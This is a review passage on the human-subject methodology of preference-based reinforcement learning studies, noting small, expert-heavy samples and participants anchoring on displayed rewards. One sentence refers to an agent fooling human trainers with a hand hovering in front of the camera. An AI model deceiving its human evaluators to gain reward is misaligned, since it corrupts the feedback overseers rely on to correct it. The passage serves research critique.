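Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 studies of learning from preferences published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half tested their algorithm on anyone except the authors. Of those that did, 41 per cent included non-experts, which is at most nine of the 45 studies. None gave enough information about its participants.

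Researchers use simulated trainers mainly because people are slow and expensive. *CueLearner* says that human feedback would have been impractical for the many experiments and repeated runs it needed, so people trained only the final policy, for a physical robot. Simulated trainers are reasonable for comparing algorithms, but they leave out some of the failures described above. A simulated trainer reads the true reward from the simulator, so a hand hovering in front of the camera can't fool it.

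Experiments with people also tend to have few runs. Christiano and colleagues did only one Hopper run with human answers, and the agent's progress was irregular because one contractor didn't follow the usual labelling schedule.

Muslimani and Taylor also ran their own study, with 16 people aged 18 to 70. Before anyone answers a question, their method trains the reward model on poor behaviour labelled with the lowest possible reward. With 40 or 48 human comparisons, it beat PEBBLE on two simple balancing tasks, in either final performance or speed of learning. On one of these tasks, human and simulated answers worked about equally well. But 12 of the 16 participants had a background in AI, and the researchers had chosen tasks that need few comparisons. They found no differences by age, gender or education, but the study was too small to rule them out.

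Newer studies are also small. *CRED* (2026) recruited 25 people on a university campus to compare robot movements. Participants found the questions CRED chose easier to judge and less mentally demanding. To avoid tiring them, the researchers compared only three methods and asked six questions per task with each, so the study couldn't show what happens when trainers get tired.

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning each spent 21 minutes with an interface for comparing pairs of clips and 21 minutes with one for comparing groups of clips. The instructions told them which measurement to judge by and how to break ties. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small to claim statistical significance.

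*Residual Reward Models* also includes a test with five volunteers, who answered 400 questions about a simulated arm opening a window. Agents that started from a rough reward learned faster and succeeded more often than those trained with PEBBLE. However, the volunteers could see each clip's total reward on the screen. The researchers meant this only as a soft reference, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had found that people follow such numbers closely when shown them. The volunteers may therefore have been copying the programmed reward that their judgement was supposed to replace.
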